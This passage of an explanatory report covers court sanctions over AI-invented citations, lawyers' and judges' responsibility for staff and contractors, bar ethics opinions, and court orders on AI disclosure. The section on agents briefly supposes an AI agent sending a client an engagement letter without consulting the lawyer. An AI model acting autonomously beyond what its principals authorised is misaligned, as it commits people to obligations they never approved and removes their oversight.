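Other clients have also had to share the costs of their lawyers' errors. *Attorney sanctioned after including AI generated hallucinations* (Public Personnel Law, 2025) describes a New York case in which a lawyer filed a brief with an invented citation, then opposed sanctions with a second brief containing more. He blamed colleagues he had not supervised properly. Justice Joel Cohen wrote that lawyers who don't check their work "prejudice their clients", and made the clients jointly liable with the lawyer for the other side's costs.

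### Contractors

In *Reddy v Saroya*, an appeal in Alberta, Canada, a Calgary lawyer filed a factum (a written appeal argument) that an outside contractor had drafted with a language model. The lawyer bans generative AI at his own firm, and the contractor may have lied to him about using it, according to Mach (2025) in *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible…*. The lawyer told the court that he had been ill and busy (McKercher LLP, *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*) and that the contractor had delivered the factum late (Mondaq, *The Cost of Using AI to Generate Fake Case Law*).

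A few days before his own factum was due, the opposing lawyer contacted the Calgary lawyer because he could not find several of the cases. The Calgary lawyer suggested typing errors were to blame and showed no urgency. In fact, seven cases, nearly half of those listed, did not exist. More than a week after the opposing lawyer had filed, the Calgary lawyer asked to amend his factum. The new version removed the false cases but also strengthened his arguments, so the opposing lawyer had to answer it again.

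In September 2025 the Alberta Court of Appeal told the lawyer that he "bears ultimate responsibility" for the factum. It ruled on costs in *Reddy v Saroya* (2026). Alberta's judges can order a lawyer to pay costs personally only for serious misconduct, meaning at least a marked departure from reasonable conduct. The lawyer argued that his conduct was "mere inadvertence" and that penalising it would have a "chilling effect on the profession". The judges disagreed, partly because of how he had behaved after the opponent's warning, and ordered him to pay $17,550 plus tax.

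They also pointed to a court rule that requires a factum to link to every authority it cites or attach a copy. If the lawyer had followed it, he would have found the invented cases before filing, whatever the contractor had told him about AI.

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, a 2025 case in the federal district court in Arizona, the law firm's procedure was for its owner to screen each case, a paralegal to assign it to a brief writer, a supervising lawyer to spot-check the citations, and the owner to review the brief before signing. The firm had also sent the contract lawyer who wrote the brief another court's warning about AI, and she had acknowledged it. At most seven of the brief's 19 citations were sound. Three were to cases that did not exist, which the brief attributed to three judges of that court.

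The supervising lawyer had evidently read the brief for its substance, since she told the owner that the arguments were "great" but that parts of the medical analysis needed work. A real spot-check would probably have exposed the problem. If seven of the 19 citations were sound and she had picked three at random and read the judgments, the chance of seeing only sound ones was under 4%. Magistrate Judge Alison Bachus concluded that nobody had followed the procedure at any level.

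The owner said she had relied in good faith on an experienced writer and the internal review. Bachus treated this as a claim that the owner did not know anyone had used AI, and answered that a signer has "a duty to know" by reviewing the document. The owner also argued that losing her permission to appear in Arizona would make it harder for people claiming benefits to get a lawyer. Bachus struck the brief, removed her from the case, and ordered her to write to the three judges and send the decision to every judge handling one of her cases. The owner's client then had to find another lawyer or continue without one.

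### The lawyer's daughter

In *Boston v. Williams*, a Georgia lawsuit against the comedian Katt Williams, 17 of the 24 cases in a brief were invented, misquoted or irrelevant. According to Technology Law's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions*, after the defendants exposed the errors, the plaintiffs' lawyer said she had uploaded the wrong version while distracted by problems in her life. At a hearing, she added that she had asked her daughter, who was neither a lawyer nor a paralegal, to draft the brief. When Judge William Ray ordered her to explain, she asked him to step down for being disrespectful to her, and in the same request she admitted that AI had generated the brief.

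Ray doubted the story about the wrong version because the supposedly right one contained at least one of the same errors, and a later motion cited another invented case. He ordered the lawyer to tell all her clients with federal cases in his district about his findings, and to file a copy of his decision in every case she has there for the next five years.

### What blaming someone else achieves

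None of these lawyers escaped a penalty by naming the person who had supplied the error. If that worked, lawyers would benefit from not supervising the people they hire.

As a result, the supplier often goes unexamined. In *Mavy*, the owner blacked out the contract writer's name, and Bachus accepted this because Rule 11 applies to the lawyer who signs. She did not decide whether the writer had used AI. The firm stopped using the writer, but the next firm to hire her may never hear about the case.

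Asking a contractor about AI is a weak safeguard too. The Calgary lawyer received a false assurance. In *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*, Technology Law suggests asking fellow lawyers whether they used AI, but warns that the question is "borderline offensive". Looking up the cases avoids that awkwardness and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

### A victim's statement written with Copilot

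A court document can also contain claims that nobody can look up. In England, crime victims can make a personal statement about how the crime affected them, which the judge considers when sentencing. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, describes a police officer investigating a case of grievous bodily harm. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep.

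The officer had little excuse, since the prompt recorded what they wanted. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the officer was removed from frontline duties. But the judges refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

Only the mother could say whether the statement matched what she felt, and she might hesitate to correct a police officer who seemed to be on her side. The defence could compare the statement with the interviews, but only if it had the transcript and some reason to look. Knowing that a model wrote the text therefore matters much more for this kind of evidence than for a legal citation, which can be checked in a database.

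### Opponents who did not look

A lawyer answering a brief has good reason to look up its cases, because exposing a false one damages the other side. Opponents caught the errors in *Reddy* and *Boston*, as they had in *Lexos* and *Leiske*. But in *Mavy*, the government's lawyers answered the brief without mentioning that three of its cases did not exist. The only citation they challenged was to a real judgment, which they said rested on outdated regulations.

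*Nuvola, LLC v. Morgan Wright* (2025), a case in Minnesota's Hennepin County District Court, shows why an opponent might not check a brief's citations. The defendant's lawyer had given an AI program real cases, expecting a brief that cited them, and filed the result without checking it. Judge Laurie Miller discovered that the brief cited invented cases after the hearing, when she looked up the main authorities on both sides. When she asked the plaintiff's lawyer why he hadn't noticed, he said he hadn't thought he needed to check because he believed he had the winning argument.

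He was right about the argument, since Miller ruled for his client. But she had to hear the motion without knowing that some of the law cited to her was fictitious. She fined the defendant's lawyer $1,000, ordered him to give five talks or articles on the dangers of AI, and referred him to the disciplinary board. She called the other lawyer's failure "troubling" but did not penalise him, because he had cited nothing false. She added that courts should not be "the last line of defense", and that lawyers on both sides must do "a basic cite-check" of each other's cases.

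Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi have said much the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* (2026) quotes both. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the judge expected "all parties" to alert the court to fictitious citations, but decided that the city did not deserve a sanction for failing to do so. In *Billups*, Judge Aycock, who later decided *Withers*, told lawyers to be diligent "in flagging AI misuse".

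In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free* and found the appeal frivolous, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. But the court refused to award the opponents their legal fees, because they had not reported the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court.

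In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight false or misused citations in a motion and began drafting an order to show cause. Judge Kearney then held the order back, apparently to see whether the other side would find the errors too.

### False cases in a judge's order

A citation gains credibility when it moves from a lawyer's brief, where everyone expects the other side to dispute it, into a judge's order, where it is part of the reason one side won. This can happen in many American trial courts when a party's lawyer drafts the decision, called a proposed order, and the judge signs it unchanged.

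The law professor Christina Frohock told Cronkite News (2025) that hallucinations "might then appear in a court order" and affect a real dispute. By then this had already happened in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia. A husband had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by public notice. She had moved to Texas, and in 2023 she asked the trial court to reopen the case because he had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in her own filing, and the order named her as the person who had prepared it. The appeals judges would not decide who, "or what", had put the cases there.

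The wife's appeal faced a further obstacle because she had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, appeals judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law. That presumption is meant for real judicial work, but here it would have protected the false cases. She overcame the presumption by showing that neither case existed. In June 2025 the judges cancelled the order and required a new hearing. They also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most they could, for an appeal brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

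In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, the lawyer for one former partner cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the other's request, according to the ABA Journal. The other partner's lawyer replied without questioning the cases and later cited them as real in a proposed order, which the judge adopted. On appeal, the man whose lawyer had drafted the order complained about the fake cases. The appeals judges agreed that relying on them was an error, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had failed to object and had put them in the order.

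In both cases, the errors passed from one lawyer's document into a judge's order by almost the same route. The wife in Georgia got a new hearing because she had objected and her side had not written the order. In California, the lawyer who had the most reason to doubt the citations had copied them.

A fake case can keep circulating after a judge has exposed it. One British tribunal judge left the names of suspected fake cases out of a published decision in case a language model repeated them. Lee (2026) quotes the judge's explanation in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. The precaution is sensible, but it also means other lawyers can't use the decision to recognise those names in a brief.

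### Orders that judges' own staff wrote with AI

In June and July 2025, two federal judges issued decisions containing errors that had come from their own offices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists them. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix included made-up quotations and gave the wrong outcomes for earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in both cases.

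Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked for an explanation. Neals (2025) replied that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that somebody had put an early draft on the public record by mistake. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the cause was "a lapse in human oversight". Both judges said their drafts normally go through several levels of review, which these had missed. Their sentences on this point are nearly identical, so the letters are probably not independent accounts. Neither judge explained who had released his draft or how it got past him.

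The explanation is close to the one Bachus rejected in *Mavy*, where a firm also had a review procedure that nobody followed. Grassley compared judges with lawyers in a speech, which the committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He said that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior, and that judges put their names on orders just as lawyers do on filings. But Rule 11 does not apply to judges. The two judges had to account for the errors to a senator and to the courts' administrative office, and neither described any penalty for himself.

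Neals withdrew his opinion the day after the defence lawyers wrote to him, and Wingate replaced his order within three days of issuing it. Neals's opinion relied on an intern's unauthorised research, and in the weeks before he withdrew it, plaintiffs in an unrelated lawsuit against Outlook Therapeutics had cited it to support their case. They dropped the citation after the defence pointed out the opinion's errors, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*.

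Neals and Wingate also removed the flawed documents from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley wanted the originals restored to the record. Leaving them there with a prominent warning would have served both purposes and let people who had already read or cited them see what was wrong.

Neals has now put his ban on generative AI in writing. This may help, but the intern had already ignored both Neals's spoken ban and the law school's policy. Wingate's new procedure is more promising. A second law clerk must review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Like Alberta's rule on links, requiring printed copies would catch an invented case even if no one admitted to using AI.

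### Who should bear the cost of another check

An opponent is in some ways a better checker than a colleague, because reviewers on the same team may miss the same errors and an opponent has a motive to find them. April Dawson, a law professor who follows these decisions, told the ABA Journal that to represent their clients properly, lawyers already have to read the cases their opponents rely on. She thinks the courts are asking for little that is new. Software such as Westlaw's Quick Check speeds up the search by listing the authorities in an opponent's brief.

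Volokh points out that checking citations with software still takes time and money, because a lawyer has to confirm each error the software reports and write it up for the court. A lawyer who raises a false citation on a side issue may also look petty. The client pays for this work and may not get the money back. Miller's $1,000 fine went to the court, and the opponent in *Reddy* was compensated only after further rounds of argument. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees "a slippery slope" towards punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

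The burden is heaviest for people without lawyers. They can search for a case on a free site, but many won't know that they should, or how to tell whether a real judgment supports the argument. Grassley noted that well-resourced parties had caught the errors in the two judges' orders, and feared that the errors might have gone unnoticed in a poor litigant's case.

Whether the duty makes filers more careless depends on what happens when an opponent finds an error. A colleague who finds one fixes it quietly and the drafter pays no fine, but an opponent usually tells the judge, which makes a penalty more likely. In the earlier invented example about co-signers, a lawyer who knew that no colleague would check faced an expected fine of $150. The expected fine would rise to $270 if opponents' checks raised the court's chance of noticing a false citation from 50% to 90%.

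The effect reverses if filers can rely on opponents to check their work for free. A filer can withdraw a document once an opponent seeks Rule 11 sanctions, so a careless lawyer may get a correction at someone else's expense and avoid a fine. *Noland* creates a different problem, because the court's refusal to award the opponents their fees gave other lawyers a reason to check but also spared the losing side a bill it might otherwise have had to pay. A court could avoid this by making the filer pay the same amount into court. Nobody has measured whether lawyers check less when they expect opponents to do it. The experiments on shared checking used partners with a common goal, so they are a poor guide to how adversaries behave.

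The case for holding people responsible for false citations is stronger when they adopt them. The California lawyer put the fake cases into her own proposed order, and a judge who signs such an order makes its reasoning the court's. Miller made roughly this distinction when she criticised a lawyer for not checking his opponent's cases but penalised only the lawyer who had cited them. The distinction also suggests that judges, who don't have time to verify every citation in every brief, should look up the few cases on which their own orders depend.

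Requiring filers to link to or attach every authority, as Alberta does, would make all of these checks faster. The filer would do the searching once, and an opponent or judge could open each case in seconds. Somebody would still have to read the judgments to find misused ones. Courts would also have to enforce the rule. The Alberta court accepted a factum without the links, and the opponent had to search for seven cases that did not exist.

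## What ethics opinions require of supervisors and firms

American lawyers answer to both judges and rules of professional conduct. A judge who sanctions a false citation deals with one document, and mostly with the people who presented it, but the conduct rules cover advice, contracts and research memos as well as court papers. A lawyer who breaks them can lose their licence. Some of the rules apply to managers and supervisors, who can break them without having signed or read the faulty document.

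Each state adopts its own rules, usually based on the Model Rules published by the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation. Ethics committees at the ABA and the state bars publish opinions on how the rules apply to new situations. These opinions are advisory, so a disciplinary court can disagree with them, but a lawyer who has followed one is much easier to defend.

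### A duty to have a system

The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* closely follows the template for the rule on supervision. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures "giving reasonable assurance" that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Lawyers are also responsible for a colleague's violation if they ordered or knowingly approved it. Managers and supervisors are responsible, too, if they learn of the violation in time to limit the harm and do nothing.

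Apart from this, lawyers generally don't face discipline for what a colleague did. A false citation therefore doesn't prove that the firm's managers broke a rule. But managers who never set up a way to check work could be in breach before anything goes wrong. The firm in the *Royer* case, which had no AI policy, was at least close to that position.

Rule 5.3 creates similar duties towards people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. According to the comments in the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 5.3*, it also covers people outside the firm who work on its cases. Ethics committees have mostly put AI under this rule. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) describes AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". The Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas' *Opinion 705* (2025) compares the risks to those of relying on "inexperienced or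 overconfident" assistants. The comparison helps in deciding who is responsible, but it is less useful as a guide to supervision, because a partner who asks where a case came from can usually trust a paralegal's answer more than an AI's.

What counts as reasonable depends on the firm. Under the Kansas comments, informal supervision is ordinarily enough for a few experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate measures. The comments also allow firms to rely on ethics courses, but the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) warns that education alone does not satisfy the managers' duty. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests* suggests starting with a policy that the firm trains people on, updates and enforces.

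An unenforced ban like the one in *Lexos* would fall short of that standard. Sullivan & Cromwell is a harder case. The firm had tracked training and a separate citation review, and the errors in its motion do not show that its managers' efforts were unreasonable. Much would depend on whether anyone at the firm confirmed that the reviews took place.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024. In its own 2025 opinion, the Alaska Bar Association listed the ABA and at least eight other jurisdictions as having reached similar conclusions.

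The committee created no new duties. Under the rule on competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can do and how it fails, though not an engineer's knowledge. Under the rules on honesty towards courts, they must review AI output before submitting it and correct errors, including misleading arguments and omitted controlling judgments. Managers must set clear policies on which uses the firm permits. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that lawyers and staff meet their professional obligations when they use the tools.

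The honesty rule prohibits statements that a lawyer knows to be false. A lawyer who believed an invented case was real is therefore more likely to be charged with incompetence than dishonesty, unless they later learn the truth and fail to correct the record.

The most debatable part of Opinion 512 is how much of an AI tool's work a lawyer must check. The committee decided that this depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if he or she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts by hand and found them accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking if the lawyer's experience with it justifies relying on it.

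If a lawyer checks the summaries of 50 contracts picked at random from 1,000 and finds no mistakes, the lawyer can be fairly confident that no more than about 58 of the 1,000 summaries are wrong, but not that the number is much lower. Even if 5.8% of the summaries were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. This level of assurance may be enough for a first sort of the contracts, when somebody will read the important ones later. It is not enough for a brief, where one invented case can bring a sanction and looking up every cited case takes an afternoon at most.

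The allowance for familiar tools is riskier. The students in the circuit-board experiment checked less carefully after the robot because it had a good record. The partner in *Lacey* had used two legal research products alongside Gemini.

### The earlier opinion on outsourcing

Long before generative AI, law firms sent research and document review to contractors, some of them abroad. The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) allows this as long as the lawyer who outsources the work remains ultimately responsible for it. That lawyer has to choose competent people and oversee their work. The committee suggested checking references and security, interviewing the main lawyers and perhaps visiting the premises. If the contractors trained in a country with weak legal education or discipline, the lawyer should check their work more closely.

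The committee concluded that Rule 5.1 covers contractors, even though the comments to the rule refer to supervising lawyers "in a firm". It reasoned that excluding contractors would mean a lower standard of care for outsiders than for colleagues, when in many respects the standard should be higher.

The firm in *Mavy* had sensibly warned its contract writer about AI, but it failed at oversight, which is half of what the ABA described. A firm that buys AI software can easily make the same mistake by vetting the supplier thoroughly and then trusting the software's answers without checking them. Vetting is also harder than it looks, because a supplier's product may run on other companies' software, which the Oregon State Bar says the lawyer should investigate too (*Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, 2026).

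### When a junior lawyer may rely on a supervisor

The associate in *Lexos* did what his superiors had asked and still broke Rule 11. Professional conduct rules are slightly more lenient toward juniors. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* requires lawyers to follow the conduct rules even when acting on someone else's orders, but protects a junior who acts on a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty".

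That protection applies only when the question is arguable. The comments give the example of whether two clients' interests conflict. Careful lawyers can disagree about that, so someone has to decide. If a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers are equally responsible for getting it right. Whether to file a brief when no one has looked up its cases is such a question.

*The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct*, an essay in *The Professional Lawyer*, argues that the protection applies so rarely that even a hypothetical example is hard to invent, and that a junior who follows unethical instructions shouldn't escape responsibility anyway. Opinion 512 may provide an example, though. If a partner decides that hand-checking 50 of 1,000 contract summaries is enough, an associate who would have preferred to check 100 can reasonably accept that decision.

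A junior has a second defence. Under the comments, a subordinate who files a frivolous document at a supervisor's direction commits no violation unless the subordinate knew it was frivolous. Rule 11's test is objective, so ignorance was no defence for the *Lexos* associate. The same filing can therefore violate Rule 11 without supporting a disciplinary charge of frivolous filing, though the junior could still be charged with incompetence.

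The State Bar of California places more responsibility on junior lawyers. Its committee on professional conduct replaced its 2023 advice with the *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the new guidance, subordinates must judge for themselves whether a supervisor's instructions on AI are consistent with their own duties. This is right in principle, but as *Johnson* showed, an associate may find it hard to question additions by the head of a practice group.

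### Where the opinions differ

Committees agree that the lawyer remains responsible for the work. They differ on what clients should hear about AI and on how much of its output somebody must check:

| Opinion | Telling clients | Checking output |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Depends on the facts; informed consent before client information goes into a tool that learns from what users enter | Depends on the tool and the task |
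| Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas (2025) | Consider explaining the risks if confidential information is involved; consent may be necessary | Always verify the accuracy of any response |
| Alabama State Bar (May 2026) | No general duty; consider telling them, and answer honestly if they ask | Check every citation in a legal database and every factual summary against its source; have a second person review briefs |
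| State Bar of California (2026) | Must consider telling them, including how the lawyer will use the technology | Apply professional judgment to all outputs used in legal services |

The ethics opinions differ less than they seem to on telling clients about AI use, because even the strictest wording leaves the decision to the lawyer. A California lawyer who thinks about disclosure and says nothing has still "considered" it. However, California lawyers must obey a client's instructions limiting AI use, so large clients with their own AI policies can set limits by giving such instructions.

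A better test of when to tell clients about AI use may come from the ABA's old advice on temporary lawyers, which Opinion 08-451 repeats. A firm does not ordinarily have to tell a client about a temporary lawyer it supervises closely, but it must if the lawyer will work independently. By the same reasoning, a client has little need to know that AI suggested search terms, but has a strong interest in knowing that AI summarised contracts nobody read.

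The disagreement over checking is more serious. A lawyer who tests a sample of contract summaries and relies on the rest has followed the ABA's example, but has not met the Texas committee's recommendation to verify "any responses". Alabama's list is the most practical of the four. It recommends reviewing an AI draft for substance, as one would a first-year associate's, rather than just proofreading it. It also recommends keeping a record of the tool, the date, the request, the output and the checks. Such a record would have shown the associate in *Lacey* where the outline's citations came from and that nobody had looked them up. But these practices are only recommended, so an Alabama lawyer who skips one has not necessarily broken a rule.

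### California's attempt at a stricter rule

In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider turning its advice on AI into binding rules, and the bar's committee approved a first draft in March 2026. The draft would require lawyers to verify every AI output (LawSites, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026).

After public comments, the committee softened its proposal. Under the June version, set out in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would exercise professional judgment about what they put into a tool and what comes out. They would still have a strict duty to verify that legal authorities exist and are accurate, whether they cite them to a court, a client or another party. The amendments are not final, and the State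 Bar of California's *Public Comment* page shows them open for comment until 12 January 2027.

The California legislature moved faster, and its new statute, Senate Bill 574, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and may not file a paper containing any citation they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that this second duty covers citations from every source, including an associate, a paralegal or an old brief.

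That is a large change for supervisors. Under Rule 5.1, a partner can delegate the citation check to an associate and make sure it gets done. Holland & Knight reads the statute as barring a partner who files the brief from relying on the associate's check at all. The statute also applies however the error arose, so nobody has to work out whether AI was involved.

### Agents that act without being asked

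The opinions so far mostly address lawyers who ask an AI a question and read the answer. But an AI agent can take a series of actions with little or no human involvement. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of an agent that notices a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client and enters the deadline in the calendar.

Oregon's opinion, approved in February 2026, concerns AI chatbots and agents that deal with prospective clients. An agent told to sign up a client might send an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the firm could acquire a client, and the duties that go with one, before any lawyer knew about the person. The Oregon bar thinks it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions.

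Other bars are stricter. Alabama's bar advises against using AI agents on client matters without a documented human check before the agents act. It also calls on firms to define in writing what an agent may do alone and to audit its logs. California's guidance prohibits lawyers from letting AI file documents or communicate with a court autonomously, and requires more oversight of more autonomous systems. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for managers; direct supervisors; subordinates; vendors and automated systems; and systems authorised to act.

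The Alabama bar also reprints a lawyer's ten proposed "commandments" for legal AI agents, one of which is that they shall not hallucinate. No developer can guarantee this, and both the bar and the lawyer accept that attorneys must still supervise the agents.

An agent may produce many intermediate outputs for one document, which makes a duty to verify every output hard to apply. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* argued for an exception under which thorough verification of the final output would be enough. This is persuasive for a brief, because a false citation is as visible in the final version as in an earlier draft. The argument is less persuasive when an agent chooses which documents to read, since a careful check of the final memo may not reveal that the agent never opened an important document. A check at the end is also too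 late for an email that a client has already received.

### A wrong summary from an approved tool

Suppose a partner asks an associate whether a client can cancel a supply contract. The associate uses an AI research tool that the firm has approved. The tool finds a real judgment in which the court refused to allow cancellation, but summarises it as allowing cancellation. The associate puts the summary into a memo, and the partner advises the client to cancel.

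The associate had to read the judgment before relying on it. The firm's approval of the tool suggests that it keeps information confidential and is reasonably reliable, but doesn't make a particular answer correct. An instruction from the partner to skip the reading would not excuse the associate, because no reasonable argument supports basing advice on an unread judgment. If the partner had asked only for a quick list of cases to read later, the associate could have handed over the summaries, preferably labelled as unchecked.

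Reasonable supervision here would mean giving the associate enough time, making clear that someone must read the cases, and asking whether anyone had. The partner did not have to repeat all the research. But the partner owes the client competent advice, so if the whole answer rests on one judgment, the obvious precaution is for the partner to read it. If the partner discovers the mistake while there is still time to prevent or reduce the damage, they must tell the client promptly.

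The firm's managers had to learn how the tool fails before approving it, state in writing what users must check, train them to check it, and have some way of noticing when they don't. If the managers did all this and the associate ignored it, they probably complied with Rule 5.1, even though the client received bad advice. They probably didn't comply if they only circulated a list of approved tools.

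No judge or opponent is likely to see this memo. The client may discover the error only after cancelling the contract and being sued, and by then it could be hard to establish who read what. None of the four opinions in the table clearly requires the associate to tell the partner about the AI, although the record Alabama recommends would show the partner that it was used.

### Flexible standards and weak enforcement

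The words "reasonable" and "appropriate" leave much to the judgment of the person whose work is in question. A busy lawyer can decide that a familiar tool needs little checking. The lawyer will usually be right, which makes the next check seem even less necessary.

There is still a good case for flexible standards. Tools change faster than rules, and the Texas committee called its opinion a "snapshot". A sole practitioner and a firm of 1,000 lawyers need different procedures. A rigid rule can also require too little. A lawyer who had to confirm only that each case exists could comply and still miss the wrong summary in the example above. The Daily Journal article adds that lawyers may ignore rules they find unworkable.

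These arguments are weakest for citations in court filings, where checking takes little effort, the task hardly varies and a missed error does serious harm. It therefore seems sensible for California to combine a strict duty for citations with a flexible one for everything else.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than vagueness. Disciplinary authorities mostly learn of AI errors when a judge, opponent or client reports them, and many of the lawyers in earlier sections came to their attention through a court referral. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* shows how much depends on the judge. A lawyer for the insurer had filed several motions with invented cases and quotations, and the Los Angeles judge set the sanction one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the state bar.

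No national count of discipline for AI errors seems to exist, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In one of the first, *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had invented cases in his motion. He did not tell the judge, and when the judge raised the problem he blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest conditional on probation. Because he had also lied, the case doesn't show what the penalty for carelessness alone would be. A California State Bar judge refused to send a lawyer accused over AI citations to the bar's alternative discipline programme and doubted there could be grounds for doing so, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

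Both cases are about a lawyer's own filings. The managers' duty to have a working system is the most useful part of these rules for preventing errors, but also the hardest to enforce, because nobody complains about a missing procedure until it leads to a mistake. Judges have done some of the enforcement. Robinson made the managing member of Buether Joe file a checking procedure with the court, which is close to what Rule 5.1 already required of him.

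The Alabama State Bar suggests that firms govern AI as seriously as they manage trust accounts, which hold clients' money. Some states audit those accounts at random. A bar could audit citation checks the same way, by asking a firm to show who opened each cited judgment, and when, for a few recent filings.

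## What orders requiring disclosure or certification of AI use achieve

Since 2023, many judges have told lawyers in advance what to do about AI, instead of only punishing false citations afterwards. They mostly do this through a court's local rules or through standing orders, which apply to every case before a judge or court. Some require a statement about AI with each filing. Whoever makes the statement can report only what they know, and in many of the cases above the signers did not know that anyone had used AI.

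### Four kinds of order

In its 2025 *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge*, the New York State Unified Court System's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence sorted court rules on AI into four kinds. Some only remind filers of their existing duties, some require them to disclose AI use, some require them to certify that somebody has checked the output, and some ban AI altogether.

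| Kind | Example | Operative words | Who must act, and when | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Southern District of Texas | Signers "will be held responsible for the contents of that filing" | Whoever signs, before filing | Nothing about this document |
| Disclosure | Northern District of Texas | "must disclose this fact on the first page" | The party filing a brief, in the brief | That AI was used, or a claim that it was not |
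| Certification | A judge in the Northern District of California | "lead trial counsel has personally verified the content's accuracy" | The lead trial lawyer, with any submission containing AI text | That AI was used, and that a particular lawyer claims to have checked it |
| Ban | Judge Christopher Boyko, Northern District of Ohio | No AI "in the preparation of any filing" | Everyone who drafts, throughout the case | Nothing, unless somebody reports a breach |

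The committee's survey, based on rules collected up to June 2025, has about 90 entries. It marks about 60 as requiring disclosure and just over 40 as requiring a special certificate, with many requiring both. It marks only six as bans. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists only five bans, compared with 145 entries that require disclosure or verification, though it counts individual decisions alongside general orders.

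Harvey, a legal AI product, extracted and analysed the rules in the New York survey, and the compilers warned that they had not reviewed everything. A court in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, and a federal judge in Dallas used almost the same certificate, but the survey marks only the Dallas one as requiring disclosure. The survey also includes orders that judges have since dropped, such as the Dallas order.

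### Judge Starr's certificate and the Fifth Circuit's refusal

Brantley Starr, the Dallas judge, issued his order in May 2023, soon after the false citations in *Mata* came to light. *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) reports that lawyers welcomed the order as a reminder of their duties when there was no statewide or national guidance. Other judges copied the order's wording.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces the first version of Judge Starr's certification requirement, which concerned a filing already written. Under a later version, lawyers filed the certificate when they joined the case. Starr's form, the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, had them promise in a single sentence that AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted. A lawyer who used AI every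 day could therefore sign the same form as one who never used it. Starr received a promise that any AI drafting would be checked, but did not learn how lawyers had written a particular brief.

Bloomberg Government's *US Judge Open to Undoing AI Order If Flaws Become Well Known* (2024) reports that Starr said in April 2024 he could revoke the order if people became more aware of AI's flaws. He has since dropped it because the whole district now has a disclosure rule, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Copy Requirements for Electronic Filing*.

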